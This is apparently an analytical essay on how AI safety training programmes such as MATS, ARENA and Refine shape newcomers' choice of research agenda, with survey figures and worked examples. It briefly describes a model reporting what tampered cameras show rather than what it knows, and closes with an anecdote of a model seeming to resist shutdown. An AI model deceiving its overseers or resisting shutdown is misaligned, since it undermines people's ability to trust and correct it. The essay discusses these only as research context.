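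Fellows were less likely to tick lack of experience with a specific agenda as an obstacle at the end of the fellowship than at the start. This was nearly bound to happen after ten weeks of working on one, so it may have little to do with conflicting accounts. A fellow could tick the obstacle at the start because they hadn't yet practised the agenda they were certain about, and stop ticking it at the end while wondering whether they had picked the wrong one.

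Rocket and colleagues discuss seven obstacles, and none of them is uncertainty about which agenda to pursue. Fellows could also write in an answer under "Other", and the quoted answers mention time, letters of recommendation, research taste, funding for a PhD, job interviews and getting past a lab's first look at a CV. Of these, only research taste is close to uncertainty about agendas. People are much less likely to write in a worry than to tick one, so the absence of confusion from these answers is weak evidence that fellows weren't confused.

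The question was worded in terms of a successful career, which a fellow could have while working on an agenda that turns out not to reduce any risk. A fellow who had drifted into the wrong agenda and was doing well there would have had no obstacle to report.

The share of summer fellows who named their publication record rose to 75% by the end of the programme, while the share of winter fellows fell. Rocket and colleagues think the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly". Yet MATS staff had explained after the summer programme that some mentors told fellows to care less about output and to change direction often, because this develops taste. A newcomer who follows that advice may learn to choose research projects well but have no output to show an employer.

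### Still unsure after seven months

Fellows said more about their uncertainty when MATS asked about it directly. After the winter programme, 36 of them continued their research from April to July 2024, with more independence and less contact with their mentors. MATS surveyed them towards the end and got 16 replies. At least 60% of respondents, so ten or more, were unsure about their career direction. They were wondering whether to do a PhD, whether to work independently, what kind of organisation to join and which research agendas were most promising.

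MATS doesn't say how many of the ten brought up agendas, and it may have been only two or three. Just as many people worried about whether they were technically ready for a job. Still, a mentor, a panel of graders and usually an outside funder had endorsed these people, and after about seven months in the field some of them didn't know which agenda was worth pursuing. Ten weeks of lectures, discussions and a compulsory theory of change had not settled the question. Mentors had postponed it for them, and they faced it again when the mentoring tailed off.

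The fellows described the first ten weeks as a time for getting to know the field and its language, and said they had only started to build momentum by the end. They had already chosen an agenda and had a mentor, so confusion between agendas can account for only part of the delay. Learning any agenda takes time, and ten weeks is about four times the learning time assumed in the ten-researcher case. If each agenda took ten weeks to learn, trying several in turn would take most of a year.

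Five months after the extension, 18 people answered a follow-up. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and three were unemployed. Joining a frontier AI company was a common first choice, but MATS could find nobody who had planned to do this and clearly succeeded. MATS attributes the unemployment to missing backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into industry, and gaps in skill or experience. It doesn't list uncertainty about agendas, though a person who can't decide what to work on will find it hard to make a backup plan.

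An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 had more replies, 123, from people who chose to answer. According to the same selection website, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skill is at the top of the table, although according to the commentary alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. No category covers a clearer view of the field or a better choice of agenda. Alumni may not have valued these, or MATS may not have asked.

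The same survey's employment figures are hard to use. For the latest group, 18 people, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which can be right only if the same employer counts as both. In a 2026 announcement, MATS reports more simply that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This suggests that most alumni stay in the field, but it doesn't show that MATS kept them there, since the programme picks people who already intend to stay. It also doesn't show whether they work on the agendas they would choose with hindsight.

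### The choice of agenda in 2026

The winter 2023–24 fellows may not be typical of people who enter now. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. MATS began running three fellowships a year in 2026, and the latest started on 28 September. Entry is also much harder, with the acceptance rate falling from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Fellows admitted now are likely to arrive with more experience, and perhaps with firmer views.

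MATS also now makes more of the choice between research agendas before fellows arrive. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. MATS now relies on what it calls a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their own projects. Each group defers to the one before it on the larger question and decides a smaller one for itself. This formalises the advice to defer on which agenda to join and form a view within it. The system depends heavily on the advisors, whom MATS tries to draw from different parts of the field.

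Applicants can now choose between mentors later than they used to. In summer 2026 they first picked a broad track, such as empirical research or theory, and had the option of saying which streams interested them. They applied to particular mentors only at the third stage, which about 600 people reached. The roughly 1,600 others never had to choose between mentors. Applying to mentors can also be a way to survey the field. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had forty mentors to choose from, interviewed with twelve and received five offers. The applicant became more familiar with several research areas in the process, but took another opportunity instead.

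However, newcomers may need a view of their own earlier. The selection site recommends that MATS keep scoring applicants on their theory of change, which it describes as a cheap and effective screen, and probably more useful than a checklist of their previous involvement in AI safety. This score favours people who can already explain how their work would reduce a risk. Newcomers who hoped a mentor would help them work that out have to do it before they get one.

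## How other training programmes handle the choice of agenda

Training programmes differ in when participants must settle on an agenda, who chooses it, and how much of the rest of the field participants see first. Some courses don't require participants to have a theory of change. If choosing between conflicting accounts slows people down, programmes that postpone the choice, or make it for them, should get them to useful work sooner.

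ARENA, the machine-learning engineering course, postpones the choice of agenda. MATS leaves much of it to mentors. Refine, which ran once, in 2022, asked participants to come up with their own agendas.

| Programme | When participants settle on an agenda | Who decides | What they see of the wider field |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's introductory courses | Afterwards | The participant | A survey in 25 to 40 hours |
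| ARENA | Afterwards | The participant | Three technical areas for a week each, plus talks |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | When applying to mentors | MATS picks the mentors, who then pick fellows from those who applied to them | Talks, and seven discussions that fellows could skip |
| Refine | During the programme | The participant, who has to invent the agenda | Five essays with different views of the problem, then two weeks on how science makes progress |

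### Skills before a choice

ARENA's participants all take the same five-week course at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with researchers and people on other fellowships. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. The next three cover interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does) and evaluations, one week each. The last week is for a short research project and careers advice. The organisers select people for their programming ability and their likelihood of going into AI safety, so applicants don't need a favourite agenda.

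Participants rated their confidence out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. The table gives the averages for the three most recent courses.

| | ARENA, September–October 2025 | ARENA, January–February 2026 | ARENA, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
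| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| "AI safety is the right field for me" | 7.7 to 8.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
| Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end | 4 | none listed | 6 |

A few of these averages vary by up to 0.3 of a point within the same report, which is too little to change the pattern. Some people on the autumn course said they had rated themselves too generously at the start, as some MATS fellows may have done. When ARENA asked the next cohort about this directly, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it right, so misjudged starting points probably don't explain that cohort's gains.

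Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. For the three research areas, the averages ranged from 1.3 weeks for evaluations to 3.5 for interpretability. The overall average was about two and a half weeks, which is also the learning time assumed in the ten-researcher case. But a week at ARENA consists of exercises and replications of published results, which don't teach someone nearly enough to judge whether an agenda is worth joining. One participant in the ARENA course of May–June 2026 doubted that it had taught the material much faster than self-study would have. For them, the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all.

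The best evidence for postponing the choice comes from the same cohort. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. Someone who had committed to an agenda in May might well have wanted a different one by the end of June. Still, a shift in career goals could mean wanting a job instead of a PhD, without any change of agenda. The cohort also became much surer that AI safety was the right field, which some people may have counted as a shift.

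When ARENA asked its May–June cohort for the most valuable thing they gained, staff counted 39 gains in the answers. Eighteen were technical skills and knowledge, and only four were better career prospects or direction. When participants learned about the wider field, it was often over lunch and dinner. One valued "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important", and a participant in ARENA's autumn 2025 course also liked finding this out. Learning this is useful to someone who knows the field only from reading lists, but it is also close to the downloading of a consensus that worried tsvibt.

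ARENA also influences participants' eventual choice of agenda through what it teaches. They try interpretability and evaluations but have no comparable week on agent foundations. Staff added material on AI control and on the study of misaligned models for the May–June course, and participants asked for scalable oversight as well. One participant wondered whether interpretability should get less time now that companies' priorities were changing. Across the three courses, 32 of 82 people named interpretability as their favourite part and six named evaluations. Since the surveys ended on the last day, they can't show whether people went on to work in the area they had enjoyed.

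### A programme for new agendas

Conjecture, an AI safety company, started Refine because Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, thought the field had too few approaches and that none of them looked like a full solution. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he blamed mentoring for part of this. He argued that newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach. He thought courses had the same effect, and that Richard Ngo's commitments as a researcher had strongly influenced AGI Safety Fundamentals, a forerunner of BlueDot's present courses.

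Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi acted as a generalist who tried to see the value and faults in almost any approach. Before the programme, participants read five essays chosen for their different views of alignment, including one by Soares on the sharp left turn and one by Christiano on his research method. For two weeks they discussed the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment hard to study.

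The other ten weeks repeated the same cycle. A participant proposed an idea, and Shimi went through its assumptions, most interesting part and limits. If there was no clear way to improve or extend the idea, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise, the next round took up the questions the discussion had raised.

Of the five participants, two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum in three months, about five each. Ruby and Bagiński's index page *Refine* lists one by Paul Bricman on benchmarking alignment proposals against risk scenarios, and one by Chin Ze Shen on approaching AI safety as an engineering safety problem. The lack of an assigned agenda didn't stop people from writing, though the loop required write-ups and a forum post takes much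 less work than a paper.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scores the programme 0 out of 5 for producing radically different agendas, which is what he had wanted. He reports that two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an idea. Another had moved into field-building, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several outside researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end, although some of the participants had been working on it before they came.

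Shimi blamed the programme's design. He had advertised on the usual websites, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected hard enough for people who could cope with independent research and produce their own ideas. In hindsight, he would have set more exercises, such as mapping a theory of change, and had participants attack existing models of alignment early on.

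He also came to think that "a sweeping tour of the state of the art" should have come first, although he had worried about newcomers absorbing other people's assumptions. Even with five essays and two weeks of philosophy of science, the programme had evidently not given participants a good shared picture of the problem, so he had spent part of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment. Differing accounts of the problem therefore burdened the mentor as well as the newcomers.

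A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence about the method. Even if each participant had a one in five chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be an impressive rate, a group of five would produce none 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The score is also hard to compare with other programmes, because Shimi knew of no similar figures from MATS or elsewhere when a reader asked. It is quite possible that fellows with specialist mentors start new agendas even less often.

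Conjecture planned no second cohort. Shimi had begun to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. He thought he could do more by working on that question himself. He was also glad that MATS and other programmes were growing, and had the impression that MATS was starting to show fellows more of the field than their mentor's area.

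### Courses and fellowships in between

BlueDot Impact spreads the choice over several steps, and says that most people take its AGI Strategy course first and then specialise. It also advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. This figure is hard to compare with a fellowship's because, as Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, BlueDot gives no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. BlueDot's earlier *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* calls it "very difficult" to measure directly whether graduates do more good, and concentrates on improving the course.

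In 2026 BlueDot also tried teaching people how to choose an agenda. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes four days in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September, with 24 people, some new to AI safety and some already working in it. They read primary sources, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI, and debated positions the organisers assigned them. They also wrote career memos and got comments on their plans. Arguing an assigned position is a good way to practise what Nanda recommends, understanding a view without having to hold it. The week ended too recently for anyone to know whether it changed what participants work on or helped them choose faster.

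At AI Safety Camp, participants join a project under a research lead. One edition had 130 people on 26 projects, according to the camp, and the subjects ranged from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits. Arb Research's preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. But Arb also warned that the camp draws people who are already interested and might have entered the field anyway, as Thomas-Walters notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, participants have often been considering alignment for one to three years. They may have resolved most of their confusion about agendas before they arrived.

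Anthropic delays the choice differently. Its mentors pitch projects to fellows it has already admitted, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor over four months. The projects must fit the company's research priorities, which it says include scalable oversight, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Fellows can hear several pitches, but are unlikely to hear one from somebody who thinks those priorities are mistaken. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship.

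No fellowship appears to rotate people through several agendas the way hospitals rotate junior doctors through departments. ARENA, which changes subject each week, comes closest. A fellowship could offer three-week placements with mentors who disagree, but newcomers would leave each mentor at about the time they became useful, and mentors who volunteer their time have little reason to accept that.

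### Whether postponing the choice saves time

Fellows who take a mentor's project seem to produce research quickly. Most of Anthropic's fellows publish, whereas ARENA's participants have a week for a final project. But four months with a mentor and a ready-made question should yield more papers than five weeks of lessons, whether or not conflicting accounts slow anybody down. Refine's participants averaged a post every two and a half weeks without a specialist mentor or a ready-made question. Refine would rank quite high if publications of any kind counted, but at the bottom by its own target.

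A gap of twenty points in employment rates between two programmes is poor evidence that either has the better design, because one programme's results can vary that much from cohort to cohort. At ARENA, the share of participants with a confirmed full-time safety job at the end of the course was 15% in autumn 2025, apparently zero in early 2026 and 23% that summer, although the timetable was the same each time and the staff were mostly the same. All six of the summer participants with jobs had their offers before the course began, and eight of that cohort had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

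Differences between entrants can produce such a gap on their own. Suppose people with earlier safety experience have a 40% chance of finding a job within a year, people without it have a 10% chance, and no programme makes any difference. A programme where half the entrants have experience will report that 25% found jobs, and one where a tenth do will report 13%. If the first programme assigns agendas and the second lets people choose, assigning them will appear to nearly double the success rate.

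Motivation is harder to account for than experience. Thomas-Walters reports in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that 30% of MATS alumni who answered a survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated would probably find their own way into the field. She adds that a job placement makes the field larger only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. A programme that helps participants choose an agenda quickly could therefore get them jobs sooner but only change who gets hired.

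The programmes also differ in length, money and the year they ran. Refine finished just before ChatGPT came out and the field became crowded. ARENA counts jobs on the last day of the course, while BlueDot allows six months. Anthropic reports that over 40% of earlier fellows joined the company full time, but its staff had four months to watch them work. Few other programmes can offer a job at the end.

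These problems leave no reliable evidence of a difference in jobs or in how soon people do work that others use. Newcomers probably do reach a first paper sooner through a mentor's project than through a course, because they start the research sooner. But that would be equally true if every introductory guide agreed.

ARENA could test the timing of the choice fairly easily, because its participants follow the same lessons whatever they plan to work on. Staff could ask a random half of them to pick an agenda on the first day and plan their final project around it, and ask the other half to pick at the start of the last week. Six months later, staff would ask who was still working on the agenda they had chosen. By the standard sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between 60% and 30% takes about 40 people in each group, or roughly three courses' worth of participants. Detecting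 a difference between 40% and 30% would take about 26 courses of ARENA's present size.

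## Do newcomers drift towards work that is easy to show?

Interpretability has the largest share in the figures MATS has published on its fellows' research. That alone doesn't confirm that newcomers drift towards legible work, because work can be legible in three separate ways. It can be easy to start, easy to evaluate or easy to turn into a job, and an agenda may have one of these advantages without the others.

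Nanda thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, and that this is partly because it is easy to start. In his interview with Wiblin, he says it has better tutorials than newer areas and that a beginner needs less computing power than for most machine-learning research. He also calls it "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone, because they love the idea of understanding an alien mind. Someone could join for that reason without caring how their progress looks to anyone else.

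Results in interpretability are much harder to evaluate than to produce. For example, researchers in David Bau's group trained a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Nanda explains that the researchers had instead added a much louder fact beside it. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. One of Nanda's own papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he isn't entirely sure he believes the last one. A newcomer can therefore have something to show within weeks, long before anybody knows what it means. Mathematical theory is closer to the reverse, since a proof may take years of study to produce but other mathematicians can check it.

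An agenda can also lead to jobs and still be hard to start. Nanda thinks scalable oversight generally needs a lot of computing power and access to the most capable models, which AI companies have and a newcomer working at home does not. Publications help people get hired in any agenda, and MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle more often than anything else. MATS also asked mentors what each winter 2023–24 fellow could achieve within a year. Rocket and colleagues report that, of 56 fellows, mentors thought 43 could publish as first author at a top conference, 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a research organisation. A fellow could do all three without making AI any safer. A newcomer who expects employers to look for these achievements has a good reason to avoid a problem that may yield no paper for years, however well they understand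 the case for working on it.

### How people could end up on easier problems

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most of the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Wentworth assumes this has happened and tries to explain why, so the post isn't evidence of a drift. But he describes two ways a drift could happen, and neither requires newcomers to be confused about what the problem is.

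He illustrates both with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose an AI guards a warehouse, and people judge its work from camera footage. They ask it whether the goods are still there and reward answers that agree with the footage. As long as the footage is accurate, an AI that reports what it knows earns the same reward as one that reports what the footage will make people believe. If somebody tampers with the camera, the two answers differ, but the people giving the rewards can't see that, so they have no signal to train on and no visible failure to learn from.

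In Wentworth's story, Alice spends a few months on this problem, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter. Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, but they can hardly measure whether it will help. Wentworth grants that the same would happen if Bob's work were the right work.

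Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems like Alice's and 50 on easier ones like Bob's. After a year, 10% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easier ones have something visible to show, and only they continue. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 35 on easier ones, so 87.5% of those who remain do the easier work. Nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters, and all 100 could have read the same single account of alignment. In general, if a share h of newcomers starts on hard problems, and the chance of continuing is a on hard problems and b on easier ones, the share of the remaining people who do easier work is

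(1 − h)b / [(1 − h)b + ha]

A different history could leave the same mix of 40 people. Suppose conflicting accounts do steer newcomers, so that only one in eight of the 100 starts on a hard problem, and that 40% of people continue whatever they work on. On average, this again leaves 5 people on hard problems and 35 on other work. A count of who works on what therefore can't show that confusion caused the mix.

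To tell these histories apart, a researcher would have to know what people chose when they entered, and who left or switched later. Alice stayed in the field, so a survey that only asked whether she still worked on AI safety would miss her switch. Newcomers may also start on interpretability simply because more mentors offer it. To account for this, the researcher could compare the agendas people apply for with the places available, then check whether applicants who had read several conflicting accounts chose differently from those who had read one.

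Wentworth also sees individuals turn away from hard problems, so he doesn't think selection explains everything. Carol, another of his characters, notices the difficulty with tampered sensors and briefly wonders whether an AI could be honest without anyone trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by assuming the hard part away, describing her version as useful marginal progress, or leaving the rest to future AI systems. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

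This is difficult to test. Wentworth expects anyone who loses one excuse to find another, so a good reason for choosing the easier problem would look like an excuse. He mentions a workshop at which people solving video-game puzzles reportedly made the same kind of simplifying assumption, but solving a puzzle is very different from pursuing a career. One commenter asked whether people do turn away like this, since they gain respect for pointing out new difficulties, and Wentworth insisted that they do turn away. In a better test, researchers would ask newcomers to think aloud while working on a hard problem, and record when they change the problem and whether they notice.

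Conflicting accounts could make it easier for Carol to turn back, because she can probably find one that supports whatever she does next. Wentworth's view implies that she would have found a reason anyway, so this makes little difference. But a reason that a respected researcher has published is easier to keep believing than one she made up herself.

Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to be first to build very capable AI and consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's account can just about justify racing, so the executive makes it company policy. If real companies choose this way and hire accordingly, newcomers who follow the jobs will end up working from the convenient account without having compared the two. Wentworth offers no evidence that any company did this, but even a reader who disliked the post agreed that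 companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

A theorist whom MIRI had once supported suggested that its account also steered people away from its own kind of work. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. People had little reason to begin if they believed MIRI, and little reason to take up its agenda if they didn't.

Even newcomers who accept Wentworth's argument may not know where else to go. A physics PhD student who replied to the post had only one lead, applying to MATS, and thought it would likely lead to doing streetlight research. They were advised to think about minds and AI from scratch, without letting the existing field influence them too much, and to talk to other physicists.

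### What MATS fellows worked on

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the final symposium and filled the first day. Mechanistic interpretability, a narrower category, featured in 37%. Kidd, in the discussion under the retrospective, classed 44% of the fellows as working on interpretability. These figures don't conflict, because a talk can feature interpretability when its speaker mainly works on something else. But someone who compared this cohort's figure for mechanistic interpretability with another cohort's figure for all interpretability would see a change that may not have happened.

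At the time, MATS worried about its influence on the field. Each cohort had about 60 fellows, equal to about 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers MATS estimated were in the field. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS might unintentionally steer the field by supporting too many mentors with one style of research. They thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to give more places to evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

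By winter 2025, MATS had deliberately reduced the share of interpretability work and increased the share of evaluations, oversight and control, but this description doesn't include the size of the change. For winter 2026, MATS (2026) sorted the 54 posters by its 87 fellows into six categories. The table compares these with Kidd's figures.

| Area | Share of fellows, winter 2023–24 | Posters, winter 2026 |
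|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 17 (31%) |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 13 (24%) |
| Evaluations | 18%, including demonstrations | 6 (11%) |
| Agent foundations, or "agency" in 2026 | 8% | 6 (11%) |
| Formal verification | 3% | no category |
| Governance and strategy | no category | 8 (15%) |
| Security | no category | 4 (7%) |

Interpretability's share seems to have fallen a good deal, but one column counts people and the other counts posters, which often had more than one author. Part of the fall also comes from adding governance posters. Without those eight, interpretability has 17 of 46, or 37%. Evaluations' share also fell even though MATS had planned to increase them, perhaps because the older figure also covers demonstrations of what models can do.

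The categories overlap too. Some posters were about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and MATS put several of these under interpretability and others under oversight. Moving just three posters from interpretability to oversight would make oversight the largest area.

A bigger problem with taking these figures as support for Wentworth is that he doesn't regard interpretability as a typical case of streetlighting. In the discussion of his post, he said it was much closer to the kind of field he would like to see, although he thought 90% of it was poor. He would consider it plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His main targets include debate and other forms of scalable oversight. By his standards, MATS moved towards streetlighting when it shifted places from interpretability to oversight.

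MATS has the records to look for the selection effect. In winter 2023–24, 50 fellows applied to continue into the extension, and their results could be compared by agenda. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about seven people in each group would be enough to detect the invented gap between 10% and 70%, though the formula is rough for such small groups. Detecting a gap between 40% and 70% would take about 40 in each group. Agent foundations had roughly five fellows that winter, so MATS would need to combine about eight such cohorts to reach 40. It would also have to account for differences in funding between agendas.

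None of this describes the whole field. Arb Research's headcounts come closer, though Arb acknowledges that its review mostly captures legible work. Arb estimates that several times as many people work on iterative alignment as on sparse coding. Interpretability may be prominent at MATS mainly because companies train people for other kinds of work in-house.

### The effect of mentors and jobs

MATS picks mentors first, so the mix of topics depends heavily on who is willing to teach. Nanda tried out 30 people before the winter 2023–24 programme and kept ten, who made up 16% of the cohort. Without them, all else equal, the interpretability share would have been about a third instead of 44%. One mentor's decision can therefore change the mix as much as a sizeable shift in what newcomers want.

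MATS found governance mentors much harder to get. Kidd says the programme approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. Before the two programmes that followed winter 2023–24, it approached 25 people and asked them to spread the word. Seven more people expressed interest. At about the same time, ERA, another fellowship, planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance. The programmes' priorities explain this difference better than newcomers' confusion does, although people interested in policy probably also applied to ERA more often.

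Before a careers fair that winter, 23 fellows told MATS which organisations they most wanted to meet. Their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, who worked in AI policy and said this might bias him, doubted that these were the most useful places for most fellows. He suggested the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, the evaluations organisation METR, or starting something new.

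Kidd replied that many fellows worked on agendas whose leading teams were at AI companies. He thought more people in the field now expected most of the useful alignment research to happen there. He also knew alumni who had struggled to raise money for new organisations. Nanda, who pointed out that he worked for Google DeepMind, found the preference reasonable. He said that only 18% of fellows worked on evaluations or demonstrations, and that interpretability researchers had good teams to join at the companies. He was also sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations.

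Akash answered that cause and effect probably run both ways. People want to work at a company because they like its research, but they also choose that research because they want to work at the company. He added that MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows, so what fellows want partly reflects what MATS looked for. MATS could learn more by asking applicants about careers before they choose a mentor and again after the fellowship.

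Kidd had some evidence about motives from mentors, who rated how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by that goal but might switch focus if it became too inconvenient. Mentors gave 85% of fellows a 6 or higher. Of the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at an AI company, compared with 27% of the others. This fits the idea that some people choose the research for the job.

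These percentages are based on few fellows. If they cover the 56 fellows whom mentors evaluated, only about eight were rated 5 or lower, and five of those had company mentors. If ratings were unrelated to mentor type, at least five of the eight would have company mentors about 6% of the time. Kidd thought company mentors might be stricter judges or might have had less committed fellows, and that both were probably true. Someone else replied that less committed fellows were a much more likely explanation. Someone also objected to relying on company mentors at all, because they had made the career choice that worried people.

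Pay and working conditions may matter as much as how easy the work is to show. Kidd guessed that policy jobs often have worse pay and conditions than similarly useful jobs at AI companies. He also often heard people disparage work that buys time without making alignment itself more likely to succeed, and he thought some newcomers saw evaluations and policy as passing the problem on to someone else. If he is right, some newcomers reject evaluations, which are easy to show because they produce clear scores, in order to work on the central problem.

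Wentworth puts more weight on technical knowledge. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly reach ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. In his view, people need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems, and physicists who understand those problems often see how straight away. Many of the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference, were making progress and did not seem at risk of turning away from the hard problems.

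A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that Wentworth was wrong about the background of MATS fellows. In winter 2023–24, 28% had a PhD or were studying for one, and another 30% had or were working towards a master's degree. These figures don't fully refute Wentworth's argument, because he thinks a doctorate in machine learning gives people much less general technical skill than one in physics. If he is right about skill, agreeing on a single account of alignment would do little to move newcomers onto the hard problems, because most of them still wouldn't see where to start.

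### Whether the easier work is the right work

The same reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that people are right to work where they can make progress. One way to test this is to estimate how much one more person would add. Suppose this amount equals the importance of the problem, times the chance that the person produces something useful, divided by the number of people already working on it. We divide by the number of people because the first few usually take the best opportunities.

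Take the 5 people on hard problems and 35 on easier ones from the invented example, and assume their visible output is useful. If both kinds of problem are equally important, one more person adds

1 × 0.10 / 5 = 0.02 on the hard problems, and 1 × 0.70 / 35 = 0.02 on the easier ones.

The gains are equal, so the field would gain nothing by moving anyone, even though 87.5% of people do the easier work. But if the hard problems are 20 times as important, another person working on them adds 0.40, and the best mix would have about 74% of people on them. Whether the current mix is a drift in the wrong direction therefore depends on how important each problem is, and the accounts of alignment disagree about that.

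Leo Gao, a researcher, agrees that most everyday alignment work is streetlighting, but he thought Wentworth had gone too far. He compared alignment research with AI research. Older language researchers said neural networks only matched surface patterns and had made no progress on real understanding, yet the networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. Most AI papers were useless for building general intelligence, but the field still advanced at alarming speed. He argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look at first like an attack on its hardest part.

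Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which work becomes popular. He judges a project partly by whether it would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed unpredictably along the way. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI too, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on scaling laws. His examples also give newcomers a reason to look at unpopular agendas. Gao then listed four areas that he thought might pass Wentworth's test, including scalable oversight and the study of why networks generalise. Wentworth thought almost all of this was useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, except for some mathematical work on generalisation.

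Another advantage of easily evaluated work is that people find out sooner when they are wrong. One researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream said that turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to check it against reality, and also a way to convince other people. Without such checks, a theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics that never applies to any real system. An organiser of ILIAD thought Wentworth was unfair to dismiss so much work, but also that theory would eventually have to engage with ordinary experiments to be useful.

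One commenter argued for going where fewer people are. They valued everyday alignment work but thought the next researcher would add more in theory, and worried that theorists would find it harder to attract talent and money as everyday work came to dominate. Funders can't easily help, because someone who needs five more years to reach an important result may look just like someone who will never reach one.

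Newcomers can't learn much from this dispute if each side only repeats its general position. A commenter who shares Wentworth's worries complained that he and others restate their objection without connecting it to the details of particular projects. The commenter had found that people often listen when someone discusses how their own project could fail, and may change direction. Wentworth had written a detailed critique of AI control, but he expected almost nobody to do anything useful because of it. He said he mostly writes for people who already feel that something is off about such agendas. A newcomer without that feeling may never see the two accounts applied to the same piece of work, and could reasonably follow whichever account is producing results.

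### When an agenda changes after people have joined

People who join a popular agenda may later find that its leaders have changed their minds about what it can do. Nanda once hoped that researchers would reverse-engineer models well enough to be confident that a model wasn't deceptive. By July 2025 he had moved, in Wiblin's summary, from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He thinks models are too complicated for guarantees, and that even if researchers understood 90% of one, the deception might be in the other 10%. He doesn't think any other approach will provide guarantees either.

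Some of his reasons came from his own team's experience. The team used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and 20 petabytes of storage, to build sparse autoencoders for one family of models, Gemma 2. Simple probes then detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders did. In another case, a model seemed to resist being shut down. His colleague Sen Rajamanoharan just read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish some maths problems. When he told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting. The more complex methods also had successes, such as when teams with sparse autoencoders won a contest at Anthropic to find a model's hidden objective.

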